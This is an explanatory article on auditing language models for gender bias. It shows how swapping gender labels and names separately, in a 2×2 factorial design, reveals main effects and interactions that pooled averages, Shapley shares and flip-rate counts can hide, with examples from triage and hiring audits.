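# Separating the effects of gender labels and names on bias in language models

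## Gender labels, names and the tests that change them

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes give different answers about two people whose cases differ only in gender. The text usually conveys gender through an explicit label, such as "female" or "he/him", or through a first name that most readers associate with women or with men. Many texts contain both, and researchers who change a person's gender in a text often change both at once. Fewer experiments change them separately to find out which one the model's answer depends on.

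Emergency triage, the step at which a nurse decides how urgently a patient needs care, makes a convenient example, since hospitals are piloting LLMs as an aid to it. Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, audited five models on this task with a fixed template. A case on that template, with invented clinical details, looks like this:

> Patient: Keisha, 59-year-old female
> Chief complaint: chest pain
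> Vitals: HR 96, BP 148/88, RR 18, SpO2 97%, Temp 98.4°F
> History: hypertension
> Medications: lisinopril
> Assign an ESI level from 1 to 5 and explain the choice.

The Emergency Severity Index (ESI) rates patients from 1 (resuscitation) to 5 (non-urgent). Suppose a model rates Keisha at level 3. Someone then changes only the first line of the case to "DeShawn, 59-year-old male", and the model rates it at level 2. The man would now be seen before a woman with the same chest pain and blood pressure.

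Keisha was placed one level lower, but both the gender label and the name had changed, so these two answers are not enough to tell whether the word "female" or the name mattered.

Even the weaker conclusion, that gender somehow made the difference, needs some care. The model might have answered 2 for Keisha on a second try, because models change their answers even when the prompt stays the same and the settings are meant to make them deterministic. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) run the same prompt more than once and use the rate of change as a noise floor, which they treat as a baseline for any audit. A difference caused by gender is also not necessarily wrong. Abdominal pain in a 25-year-old woman raises the possibility of pregnancy, so a different answer for a man may be good medicine. The triage audit therefore excluded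 pregnancy-related and other sex-linked complaints from its comparisons.

### Cues, swaps and removals

The text that a user or a program gives to a model is a prompt. The model splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes those numbers through many layers of computation before it produces an answer. A common word like "female" may be a single token, while a rarer name may take several. (Papers in this area often write "gender token" where they mean the label, pronouns included, however many tokens that comes to.)

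A cue is any piece of text from which a model could infer a person's demographic group. The label and the name are both cues, as are a "she" in the medical history and a drug that doctors prescribe mainly to women. The label states the person's gender, whereas the name only suggests it. Names also suggest age and race, as Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) point out in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*.

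A counterfactual pair is two prompts that are identical except for the cues being tested. If one prompt describes Keisha, a female patient, and the other describes DeShawn, a male patient, the pair tests the name and the gender label together. A pair with "Keisha, 59-year-old female" and "Keisha, 59-year-old male" tests only the label.

Both of these pairs come from a swap, which replaces a cue with its counterpart. A removal, also called blinding, deletes the cue or replaces it with something neutral, such as "the patient" for the name and "they" for the pronoun. The two operations can give different results on the same model. Suppose a model assigns level 2 to a woman, level 2 to a man, and level 3 to a patient of unstated gender. It treats women and men alike, so swapping the label changes nothing, but removing the label changes the answer every time. A removal compares a patient whose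 gender is stated with one whose gender is not, which is a poor substitute for comparing a woman with a man.

Removals also tend to be incomplete. With "female" gone from the first line, "Keisha" is still there.

Swapping or removing text is a form of ablation, an experiment that changes or removes one component to see what depends on it. Because the component here is part of the input, anyone who can send prompts and collect answers can run the test, even on a commercial model whose workings are secret. In ablation inside the model, the researcher keeps the prompt the same and alters the activations, the numbers that the layers compute while producing an answer. For example, the researcher might record the activations while the model processes "male", insert them at the same place while it processes "female", and check whether the answer changes to the one the man received. If it does, that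 place carries information about the label that affects the answer. Young and Matthews note in the triage study that methods for locating gender bias inside a model need more access than ordinary use provides.

An input ablation shows which words the model's answer depends on, and an internal ablation shows which part of the computation carries that dependence. The first may not reveal the second. A model could process "female" and "Keisha" separately and then merge them into a single internal signal of gender, or each word could affect the triage level through its own route. Changing one word would have much the same effect on the triage level in either case.

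### From job applications to language models

The method of varying names comes from labour economics. Between July 2001 and May 2002, Bertrand and Mullainathan, in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés. They gave half of the résumés White-sounding names and the other half African-American-sounding names. Employers called back 9.65 percent of the first group and 6.45 percent of the second. Because the names were assigned at random, the gap of 3.20 percentage points could only come from them. A White-sounding name increased callbacks about as much as eight additional years of work experience did.

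Bertrand and Mullainathan used names to suggest race because résumés do not state it. They considered using membership of a minority organisation instead, but rejected it because an affiliation might convey more than race. They picked distinctive names from Massachusetts birth records of 1974 to 1979, then asked people in public places in Chicago, 30 for each name, what race they would expect a person with that name to be. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively African-American by frequency but which many people did not perceive that way.

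The two economists acknowledged that some employers may not notice a name or recognise its racial content, and that they had measured only the effect of how a name sounds. It was a name-only experiment, with no labels. Gender was not their main focus, and they used women's names almost exclusively for clerical and administrative jobs. In sales, where they used both men's and women's names, women received slightly more callbacks, but the difference was not statistically significant.

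Removing gender information also has a precedent in the same literature. Bertrand and Mullainathan cite Claudia Goldin and Cecilia Rouse (2000), who compared how women fared at orchestra auditions before and after the auditions became blind.

The word "counterfactual" came into this work from another direction. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed a definition of a fair decision based on causal models, which describe which facts about a person bring about which others. Let $A$ be the protected attribute (say, gender), $X$ the other observed facts, $U$ the unobserved background factors, and $\hat{Y}$ the decision. Write $\hat{Y}_{a'}$ for the decision that the same person, with the same $U$, would have received had the attribute been $a'$. For someone whose actual attribute is $a$ and whose other facts are $x$, the decision is counterfactually fair if

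$$\Pr(\hat{Y}_{a}=y \mid x, a) = \Pr(\hat{Y}_{a'}=y \mid x, a)$$

for every possible decision $y$ and every alternative value $a'$. So take this particular woman, with everything known about her: each decision must be exactly as likely as it would have been had she been a man.

The definition holds fixed only the things that do not depend causally on $A$, so anything gender causes changes along with it. A first name is an obvious case, since parents choose it largely by the sex of the child. If Keisha had been a man, he would probably not have been called Keisha. Read this way, the definition supports changing label and name together, and the Keisha–DeShawn pair is a reasonable test of whether the model is fair. The pair does not show which words the unfairness depends on, but the definition was never meant to settle that question.

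Kusner and colleagues also explain why removing a protected attribute often fails to remove bias. Under the rule they call "fairness through unawareness", a procedure is fair as long as it does not explicitly use the protected attribute. Their counterexample is an insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers like them and have more accidents. Members of one race also like red cars but have no more accidents than anyone else, so the insurer overcharges them without ever looking at their race. Similarly, the name "Keisha" in the triage prompt can still act as a proxy for gender after the word "female" is removed.

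Swapping a name or gender label in a prompt is a much smaller change than changing someone's gender. Kusner and colleagues interpret randomising names on job applications as an intervention on one aspect of race, "race perception". This interpretation also fits language models reasonably well. Changing a patient's name from "Keisha" to "DeShawn" changes what the text signals about the patient, and the experiment measures the model's response to that signal.

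When researchers began auditing LLMs for hiring bias, they adopted the résumé design almost unchanged. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) explicitly follows Bertrand and Mullainathan but uses names as a proxy for gender instead of race. In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, Rozado (2025) gave 22 models a job description and two CVs, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, then presented each pair again with the names swapped.

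Researchers use names to signal identity partly by convention, but Young and Matthews give two other reasons in their pain study. Developers train models to respond carefully about race and sex, so an explicit label may trigger a guarded answer that a name would not. Real medical notes also often signal race or sex through a name. Across the wider literature, however, explicit statements of identity are still the most common cue, according to Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. They object to the usual practice of testing one cue and letting it stand for the whole group.

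### How large the differences are

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) provides the most useful recent measure of gender bias. The study put thirteen models in the role of a hiring manager. Each model saw one job posting and one candidate profile at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to whether it would offer the candidate a phone screen. The gender comparison used 48,048 pairs per model, each with a man and a woman applying for the same job under names that suggest the same race. The table gives results for eight of the models.

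| Model | Release | Gap in callback rate (percentage points) | Pairs where only the man advanced | Pairs where only the woman advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 1.92 for men | 1,750 | 827 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 5.80 for women | 1,137 | 3,926 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | June 2025 | 0.03 for women (null) | 1,873 | 1,886 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 2.12 for women | 1,991 | 3,008 |
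| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | 0.63 for women | 1,200 | 1,502 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 0.11 for men (null) | 1,738 | 1,684 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | March 2026 | 0.18 for women | 499 | 586 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 0.67 for women | 1,208 | 1,531 |

Both extremes come from old models. GPT-3.5-turbo is the only one of the thirteen that significantly favored men, and Claude 3 Haiku's gap of 5.80 points is large for a model that advanced only a quarter of all candidates. Among the four models released in 2026, the largest gap is 0.67 points. The direction may also depend on the task. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), which reviews earlier hiring studies, finds mostly pro-female results and suggests that the framing of the task and gendered language in the job description could reverse them. In the pain study, Young and Matthews compared a White man with patients of other races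 or sex 1,386 times and found no significant differences after correcting for the number of tests.

A gap near zero can hide unequal treatment within individual pairs. GPT-5.4-mini gave the man and the woman different decisions in 3,422 pairs, about 7 percent of the total, but these split almost evenly between favoring the man and favoring the woman. Kusner and colleagues warned that a rule requiring equality only on average is satisfied even when half of the people suffer strong discrimination and the other half benefit from it. However, Gao and colleagues report no repeat runs of unchanged profiles, so some of these differences may be noise.

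Gao and colleagues list gender among the attributes of a candidate profile, next to age and education, and they gave every profile a name that matched the gender. They do not specify whether the record that the model received also had a gender field. If it did, the 5.80 points are the effect of label and name together rather than of the name. This hardly matters to an employer who wants to know whether a model treats women and men alike, but it does matter to anyone who wants to know what the model is reacting to.

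### Label, name or combination

Suppose the difference between Keisha and DeShawn holds up over repeated runs and many similar patients. If it comes only from the label, "Keisha, 59-year-old male" should get the man's level 2, and "DeShawn, 59-year-old female" should get the woman's level 3. If it comes only from the name, Keisha should still get level 3 and DeShawn level 2 after the labels are swapped.

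The remaining possibility is that the label and name act in combination. The model may assign level 2 only when both are male. Changing either one in Keisha's prompt would then leave her at level 3, and someone who tested the cues one at a time would find no bias. Or a single male cue may be enough, in which case both mixed prompts would get level 2. Real models can also show a mixture of these patterns, with a large effect from the label, a small effect from the name, and a joint effect that differs from their sum. The original pair of prompts is compatible with all these patterns because it includes neither "Keisha, male" nor "DeShawn, female".

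## What label-only, name-only and combined changes measure

With "Keisha, male" and "DeShawn, female" added to the original pair, the same case exists in four versions. Write $f$ or $m$ for the label and $F$ or $M$ for a woman's or a man's name, so that $(m,F)$ is a patient with a male label and a woman's name. $Y(m,F)$ is the mean outcome over many cases written that way. The outcome here will be the probability that the model rates the patient urgent, meaning ESI level 1 or 2. An invented model might give these values:

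| | Woman's name ($F$) | Man's name ($M$) |
|---|---|---|
| Label "female" ($f$) | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Label "male" ($m$) | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The cells $(f,F)$ and $(m,M)$ are matched, because the label and name indicate the same gender, and the other two are mismatched. This model gives fewer urgent ratings only when the label and name are both female.

Statisticians call this layout a 2×2 factorial design. Ronald Fisher and Frank Yates developed its theory for agricultural experiments. In *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions*, Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues (2026) trace how Fisher and Yates's definitions passed into medicine. Fisher objected to experiments that vary one factor at a time partly because they throw "no light whatever" on how the factors might interact. He argued that finding this out requires testing one factor both with and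 without the other.

A simple effect is the effect of changing one cue while the other stays fixed. There are two for the label and two for the name:

$$L_F = Y(f,F) - Y(m,F), \qquad L_M = Y(f,M) - Y(m,M)$$

$$N_f = Y(f,F) - Y(f,M), \qquad N_m = Y(m,F) - Y(m,M)$$

All four differences are female minus male, so a negative number means the female cue makes an urgent rating less likely. In the table above, $L_F$ and $N_f$ are −0.08, and $L_M$ and $N_m$ are zero.

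The main effect of a cue is the average of its two simple effects:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(L_F + L_M), \qquad N = \tfrac{1}{2}(N_f + N_m)$$

Both come to −0.04, but the label does not make a difference of that size for any patient in the example. It makes a difference of 0.08 for patients with women's names and none for patients with men's names.

The interaction is the amount by which the effect of the label depends on the name:

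$$I = [Y(f,F) - Y(m,F)] - [Y(f,M) - Y(m,M)] = L_F - L_M$$

The interaction here is −0.08. Rearranging its four terms gives $N_f - N_m$, so the label and the name share a single interaction. If it is zero, the label has the same effect with either name.

Yates divided this contrast by two, which makes the interaction in the example −0.04. Halving makes the interaction as precise as the main effects, and the simple effects can then be found by adding the interaction to the main effect or subtracting it. In the undivided form used here, $L_F = L + I/2$ and $L_M = L - I/2$. If the four cells have equal numbers and equally noisy answers, the undivided interaction has twice the standard error of a main effect, so measuring it with the same precision takes four times as many cases. An audit large enough to detect a small label effect can easily be too small to detect an interaction of the same size.

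### Which prompts each swap compares

| Change | Starting from "Keisha, female" | Starting from "DeShawn, male" |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | $(f,F)$ with $(m,F)$, which gives $L_F$ | $(m,M)$ with $(f,M)$, which gives $L_M$ |
| Name only, to the other gender | $(f,F)$ with $(f,M)$, which gives $N_f$ | $(m,M)$ with $(m,F)$, which gives $N_m$ |
| Label and name together | $(f,F)$ with $(m,M)$ | $(m,M)$ with $(f,F)$ |
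| Name only, within one gender | $(f,F)$ with $(f,F)$ | $(m,M)$ with $(m,M)$ |

The last row needs explaining because "name-only swap" can mean replacing a name with one of a different gender or with another of the same gender. In their triage experiment, Young and Matthews replaced Keisha with Aaliyah, another Black woman's name, and kept the word "female", so neither the label nor the gender of the name changed. If a researcher draws both the original and the replacement at random from the same pool of women's names, each name is as likely to be the original as the replacement. The average change is therefore zero for any model, however strongly a name's gender affects its output.

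Swapping names within one gender measures how much the answers vary from, say, one woman's name to another. This gives a baseline for judging the cross-gender swap. If changing Keisha to Aaliyah moves the answer as much as changing Keisha to DeShawn, gender may have little to do with it. But the within-gender swap does not measure how much the name contributes to the effect of a change from female to male. If a model gave one answer for all women's names and a very different answer for all men's names, the within-gender swap would show no effect.

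The triage design does contain some information about the cross-gender name effect, in a less obvious place. Young and Matthews ran each woman's case as $(f,F)$, as $(m,F)$ in the label-only condition, and as $(m,M)$ in the combined condition. Subtracting the label-only effect from the combined effect leaves

$$[Y(f,F) - Y(m,M)] - [Y(f,F) - Y(m,F)] = Y(m,F) - Y(m,M) = N_m$$

which is the effect of the name under a male label. For the men's cases the same subtraction gives $N_f$. The missing cell is the woman's case rewritten as "DeShawn, female" and the man's case rewritten as "Keisha, male". Without it, no individual case has all four cells, and none can supply an interaction.

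### Why the averages always add up

Call the combined effect $C = Y(f,F) - Y(m,M)$. There are two ways to get from "DeShawn, male" to "Keisha, female" one cue at a time. Changing the name first passes through $(m,F)$, and changing the label first passes through $(f,M)$:

$$C = N_m + L_F \qquad \text{and} \qquad C = L_M + N_f$$

Adding the two equations and dividing by two gives

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}(L_F + L_M) + \tfrac{1}{2}(N_f + N_m) = L + N$$

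The interaction cancels out. The equation holds for any four numbers, so it requires no assumptions about the model. Walwyn and colleagues list it among Yates's results, along with the corresponding equation for the mismatched cells, $Y(f,M) - Y(m,F) = L - N$.

Suppose an audit team swaps labels in equal numbers of matched female and matched male originals and averages the results, then does the same with cross-gender names. Apart from sampling error, the two averages will add up to the combined effect whether or not label and name act independently, so the sum is not evidence of independence. In the invented model, adding only a female label or only a female name to a man's prompt has no effect, yet the label-only and name-only averages are each −0.04, half the combined effect of −0.08.

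To see the interaction, one has to keep the two kinds of original apart. For female originals the separate effects sum to

$$L_F + N_f = C + I$$

and for male originals to

$$L_M + N_m = C - I$$

In the example, these sums are −0.16 and 0, while the combined effect is −0.08 in both cases. The errors are equal and opposite, so they cancel when the cases are pooled.

If the originals are not evenly split by gender, the cancellation is incomplete. With a share $p$ of female originals, the pooled label and name effects sum to $C + (2p-1)I$. Women accounted for 53.8 percent of the emergency visits in the cohort from which Young and Matthews sampled their cases. At that share, the sum differs from $C$ by 7.6 percent of the interaction, or about 0.006 in the example, which few audits could detect.

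When the female and male originals describe different patients, equal numbers of each cancel the interaction only if it is the same size in the women's cases as in the men's. The sizes may well differ, because women and men come to hospital with different complaints and at different ages.

Running every case in all four cells avoids this problem. This is impossible in a clinical trial, because a patient can receive only one of the four treatments at a time. The theory therefore uses "potential outcomes", the results a patient would have had under each treatment. *Causal inference from 2^k factorial designs using the potential outcomes model* (2012) defines a factorial effect for a single unit as the average of one half of its potential outcomes minus the average of the other half. With a language model, a researcher can observe all four outcomes, with some noise, and calculate a label effect,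 a name effect and an interaction for each case. The same paper notes that the median or spread of these unit-level effects may sometimes be more meaningful than their average. For a triage model, the unit-level effects could show, for example, that the whole interaction comes from patients with chest pain.

### Dividing the credit between label and name

People who find a combined effect of −0.08 usually want to know how much of it is due to the label. If the label and name interact, the answer depends on which is changed first. In the invented model, changing the label in DeShawn's prompt to "female" has no effect, and then changing the name lowers the probability by 0.08, so all of the bias seems to come from the name. If the name is changed first, all of it seems to come from the label. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) describes the same problem in studies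 of economic inequality: a decomposition that changes one factor at a time assigns the joint effect entirely to one factor or the other, and the two orders agree only if the interaction is zero.

One popular solution is the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory. It was designed to divide a joint cost among players by adding them one at a time, recording how much each changes the total, and averaging over all orders. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, study its use for explaining a model's output, with input features as the players. In the variant they call Baseline Shapley, a feature that has not yet been added takes its value from a baseline input.

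Let the input be "Keisha, female" and the baseline "DeShawn, male". The label and the name can be changed in only two orders. The label contributes $L_M$ if it is changed first and $L_F$ if it is changed second, so its Shapley value is $\tfrac{1}{2}(L_F + L_M)$, which is the main effect $L$. The name's Shapley value is $N$. Efficiency, one of the axioms that Sundararajan and Najmi discuss, requires the shares to add up to the difference between the two outputs, which is again the identity $C = L + N$. The average effects from a balanced swap experiment are therefore Shapley values.

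This gives the averages an established basis, but they don't explain how the model works. In the example, each cue gets half the credit because the four probabilities are symmetric in label and name, and any other division would be arbitrary. Sundararajan and Najmi also show that different ways of setting up the Shapley value can produce very different attributions. The shares of "female" and "Keisha" could be quite different if the baseline were a prompt with no gender cues instead of DeShawn's.

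Averaging can also hide a change of sign. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from intensive-care records. It uses the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which divides a gap between two groups into a part explained by measured characteristics and an unexplained part, and which requires choosing one group as the reference. Among patients with a moderately raised heart rate, deaths were 3.5 percentage points more common in men. With women as the reference, differences in age, blood pressure and other admission measurements explained 2.1 points of this gap. With men as the reference, they explained −0.7 points, which was not distinguishable from zero. The Shapley answer would be the average, 0.7 points, but two small positive estimates could give the same average.

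They advise reporting both directions. For label and name, this means publishing $L_F$ and $L_M$ separately, and likewise $N_f$ and $N_m$, which requires no further model runs.

### Different models, same averages

The model used so far needs both female cues before it lowers the rating. The table sets it beside four other invented models.

| Pattern | $Y(f,F)$ | $Y(m,F)$ | $Y(f,M)$ | $Y(m,M)$ | Label $L$ | Name $N$ | Combined $C$ | Interaction $I$ |
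|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cues add up | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.60 | −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.08 | 0 |
| Both cues needed | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| Either cue sufficient | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.60 | −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.08 | +0.08 |
| Cues cancel | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.60 | −0.08 | +0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Mismatch penalised | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.16 |

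The three models with a combined effect of −0.08 also have identical label and name averages, so they cannot be told apart from results pooled across all three swaps. They would, however, respond differently to an attempted fix. If a hospital changed "female" to "male" in every woman's record before the model read it, Keisha's chance of an urgent rating would rise from 0.52 to 0.60 in the model where both cues are needed, and to 0.56 in the model where the cues add up. It would stay at 0.52 in the model where either cue is sufficient, because her name would still have its full effect.

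"Both needed" and "either sufficient" are also more similar than they sound. If a model lowers the rating only when both cues are female, then a single male cue is enough to secure the higher rating. Because the table has no neutral patient, it can't show whether the model penalises women or favours men.

The same ambiguity affects the sign of $I$. *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games* (2025) gives the usual reading in explainable AI, which is that a negative interaction between two features means they are redundant and a positive one means they are complementary. For the model that needs both female cues, $I$ is −0.08, and the redundant cues are the male ones, since either is enough for the higher rating. Counting non-urgent ratings instead gives +0.08 for the same answers, and the two female cues are then complementary. A reported sign is hard to interpret unless the paper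 also states which outcome it counted.

When the cues cancel, the female label lowers the rating by 0.08, the woman's name raises it by 0.08, and the two don't interact. An audit that used only the combined swap, as many do, would therefore find no gender bias. Separate label and name swaps would reveal both effects. Comparing the two mismatched prompts would also reveal them: "DeShawn, female" gets 0.52 and "Keisha, male" gets 0.68, a difference of $L - N = -0.16$. The model treats women and men alike as long as every record contains a matching label and name, but it could treat them differently when records include only one of the two.

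The model that penalises mismatches between name and label is harder to detect. Perhaps it processes "Keisha, male" as a clerical error and gives less weight to the rest of the record. Changing Keisha's label to "male" lowers her rating by 0.08, and changing DeShawn's to "female" lowers his by 0.08. Because effects are counted as female minus male, these two have opposite signs and average to zero. The name effects also average to zero, and the combined effect is zero. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) describes the same problem in conjoint experiments, which vary many attributes of a profile at once. Researchers usually report the average effect of each attribute, but an estimate close to zero implies only that the average effect is weak. The attribute may still have a strong influence in particular combinations.

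### Adding a cue instead of reversing it

Many studies start from a prompt with no gender in it and add cues, or equivalently start from a full prompt and remove them. The four versions of the case are then "the patient, 59 years old", "59-year-old female", "Keisha, 59 years old" and "Keisha, 59-year-old female". The corresponding contrast is

$$Y(\text{both}) - Y(\text{label}) - Y(\text{name}) + Y(\text{none})$$

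*Attributing Effects to Interactions* (VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2014) gives this as the standard measure of additive interaction between two exposures, such as a gene and an environmental risk. Drug trials often have the same form. The ISIS-2 trial, which Walwyn and colleagues use as an example, assigned 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks to aspirin, the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase, both, or neither. The benefit of receiving both drugs appeared to be about the sum of their separate effects.

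For differences in risk, Whitcomb and Naimi (2023) call a joint effect superadditive when it is larger than the sum of the separate effects and subadditive when it is smaller. Suppose the probability of an urgent rating is 0.60 with no cue, 0.54 with the label alone, 0.55 with the name alone and 0.52 with both. The separate reductions of 0.06 and 0.05 sum to 0.11, but the joint reduction is only 0.08, so the effect is subadditive. That would be unsurprising, because the word "female" already states the patient's gender and "Keisha" adds little information about it. If each cue alone lowered the probability only to 0.59, the separate reductions would sum to 0.02, and the same joint reduction of 0.08 would be superadditive.

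Whether a combined effect is subadditive or superadditive can depend on which prompt in a swap experiment is the baseline. Consider the model whose probability is lower only when both the label and the name are female. Starting from Keisha's prompt, changing the label to male, the name to a man's, or both raises the probability by 0.08, so the combined effect is subadditive. Starting from DeShawn's prompt, changing only the label or only the name has no effect, but changing both lowers the probability by 0.08, so the combined effect is superadditive. Young and Matthews use "subadditive" in a different sense, for a combined swap that changed fewer triage levels than either single swap did. The arithmetic in this section does not apply to their result because a count of changes ignores their direction.

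Adding cues can also produce interactions unrelated to the difference between women and men. Suppose a model gives an urgent rating with probability 0.60 to an anonymous patient and 0.55 to any patient whose name, gender or both appear in the prompt. Adding "female" or "Keisha" alone lowers the probability by 0.05, and adding both also lowers it by 0.05, so the effects are subadditive. Adding "male" and "DeShawn" gives the same result. All four cells of the swap design contain 0.55, so every swap effect is zero.

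In *Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?*, Liu, Yu and Liu (2026) present a benchmark of value conflicts that can be used to compare the two kinds of change on real models. They used a DeepSeek model to generate scenarios in Chinese, which human annotators screened. In each scenario, two people propose opposing decisions that prioritize different values, such as security and achievement, and the model must support one. Each of the 3,600 decision problems has five versions: no gender stated, both people men, both women, and two mixed versions in which the man and the woman exchange roles. Liu and colleagues used explicit gender labels and deliberately avoided names. They ran every version with the decisions in both orders so that a preference for the first option would not be mistaken for a gender effect. The table shows how often the supported decision changed, averaged over seven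 models.

| Comparison | Decisions that changed (%) |
|---|---|
| No gender → both men | 5.96 |
| No gender → both women | 6.38 |
| No gender → one man and one woman (two versions) | 7.30 and 7.15 |
| Both men → both women | 5.01 |
| The man and the woman exchange roles | 8.12 |

In Liu and colleagues' tests, adding gender labels alone changes 6 or 7 percent of decisions, but this comparison doesn't show whether women or men gain. Replacing two men with two women has the smallest effect in the table. The largest effect comes from exchanging the man and the woman, so that both prompts mention one of each and differ only in who proposes what. Liu and colleagues infer that the models respond more to which decision a woman or a man puts forward than to the mere mention of gender.

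The four gendered versions also form a 2×2 design, in which the two people's labels are the two cues. Replacing two men with two women therefore measures the sum of the two main effects, and exchanging the labels of a man and a woman measures their difference. Suppose a model tends to side with the woman. Then a female label on the person who proposes decision 1 raises support for decision 1, and a female label on the other person lowers it. These effects cancel in the sum and add up in the difference, as in the invented model whose cues cancel.

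The direction of the changes fits this explanation. In 98.5 percent of the cases where swapping the roles changed Qwen3-14B's decision, the model supported the woman's proposal both times. Across all the mixed prompts, it supported the woman's proposal 54.57 percent of the time and the man's 45.43 percent. Moving the female label from one proposer to the other therefore shifts support for a given decision by about 9 percentage points, compared with about 5 points for GPT-4o-mini.

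The comparisons are ranked by their averages, however, and the ranking does not hold for every model. For Llama3-8B, adding one male and one female label to a neutral scenario changed up to 11.25 percent of decisions, more than the 9.86 percent that changed when the labels were exchanged. For Qwen3-Max, by contrast, exchanging the labels in a mixed scenario changed 5.60 percent of decisions, more than the 2.69 percent that would change if the labels were deleted from a scenario with two women.

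## How the outcome measure can create or hide an interaction

The interaction in the last section was calculated from four probabilities. Published audits more often count how many decisions changed after a swap, and in whose favour. Counting decisions can make two cues appear to interact when their effects add exactly inside the model, and it can also hide a real interaction.

### Counting changed decisions

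Suppose an audit compares $n$ counterfactual pairs. In $a$ of them the model treats the female version worse than the male version, in $b$ it treats the male version worse, and in the rest it gives both the same answer. The usual summaries are

$$\text{flip rate}=\frac{a+b}{n},\qquad \text{directional ratio}=\frac{a}{b},\qquad \text{net directional count}=a-b$$

Papers often write the directional ratio as F/M. In triage, "worse" means a less urgent level.

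Only the net count follows the arithmetic of the previous section. With a yes-or-no outcome such as "rated urgent", $(a-b)/n$ is the share of male versions rated urgent minus the share of female versions rated urgent, which is $-C$ for a combined swap. Net counts from balanced label-only and cross-gender name-only swaps therefore add up to the combined count, apart from sampling error. Flip rates and ratios need not add up, because flip rates ignore the direction of each change and ratios ignore how many pairs changed.

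The measures can also rank models differently. The table covers the 9,346 pairs in which Young and Matthews swapped the label and name together. The net counts are approximate because they were calculated from the published rates and ratios.

| Model | Flip rate (%) | F/M | Net count against women |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0 | 2.15 | 410 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7 | 1.34 | 160 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9 | 1.11 | 50 |
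| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7 | 0.92 | −50 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8 | 0.92 | −170 |

The ratio shows a clear bias in Gemini-3-Flash and is close to even for Nemotron-3-Super, but their net counts are about the same size, in opposite directions. Nemotron changed its answer in roughly 4,100 pairs, so the two counts in its ratio are both near 2,000, and a surplus of 170 hardly changes the ratio.

### Why identical prompts get different answers

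Some flips have nothing to do with gender. A language model gives every next token a probability, and a setting called temperature controls how randomly it chooses among them. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should always get the same answer, but on most servers it doesn't.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why the same prompt can produce slightly different probabilities depending on how busy the server is. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so rounding can make a sum depend on the order of additions. For example, adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, but subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the chips add numbers.

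Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were the same for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the lab used calculation routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. Fixing the random seed would not have made them identical, because a seed controls only the random choice among tokens, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out.

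Rounding errors are tiny, so they matter only when two tokens are almost tied. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared a small Qwen model's output when it ran one text at a time and when it ran 32 at once. The preferred token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, and all 62 were among the 4.3 percent of steps where the top two scores were closest. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in four larger models, where probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably from run to run and those near 0 or 1 hardly varied. In triage, most of the noise should therefore fall on patients on the border between two levels, and a weak gender effect would also show up mainly in those patients.

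Young and Matthews ran 500 triage cases twice through Gemini-3-Flash to measure the noise floor, which is the flip rate between two runs of the same prompt. The result changed in 2 of 499 usable pairs, or 0.4 percent. They measured the noise floor only for that model, and used a different provider than for its main runs. They had decided in advance to attribute flip rates below 5 percent to chance for all five models.

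Young and Matthews's data suggest that 5 percent is too low for some of these models. In one condition they deleted the line with the patient's name, age and gender and changed the remaining pronouns to "they". Both prompts in a pair then have the same words, so any flip between them is noise. The flip rate was 0.5 percent for Gemini-3-Flash and 4.8 percent for GPT-4.1-Nano, but 11.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1, 13.5 percent for Mistral-Small-3.2 and 63.5 percent for Nemotron-3-Super. Young and Matthews treat these figures as the effect of blinding on gender sensitivity, but the figures cannot measure that effect if the prompts are identical.

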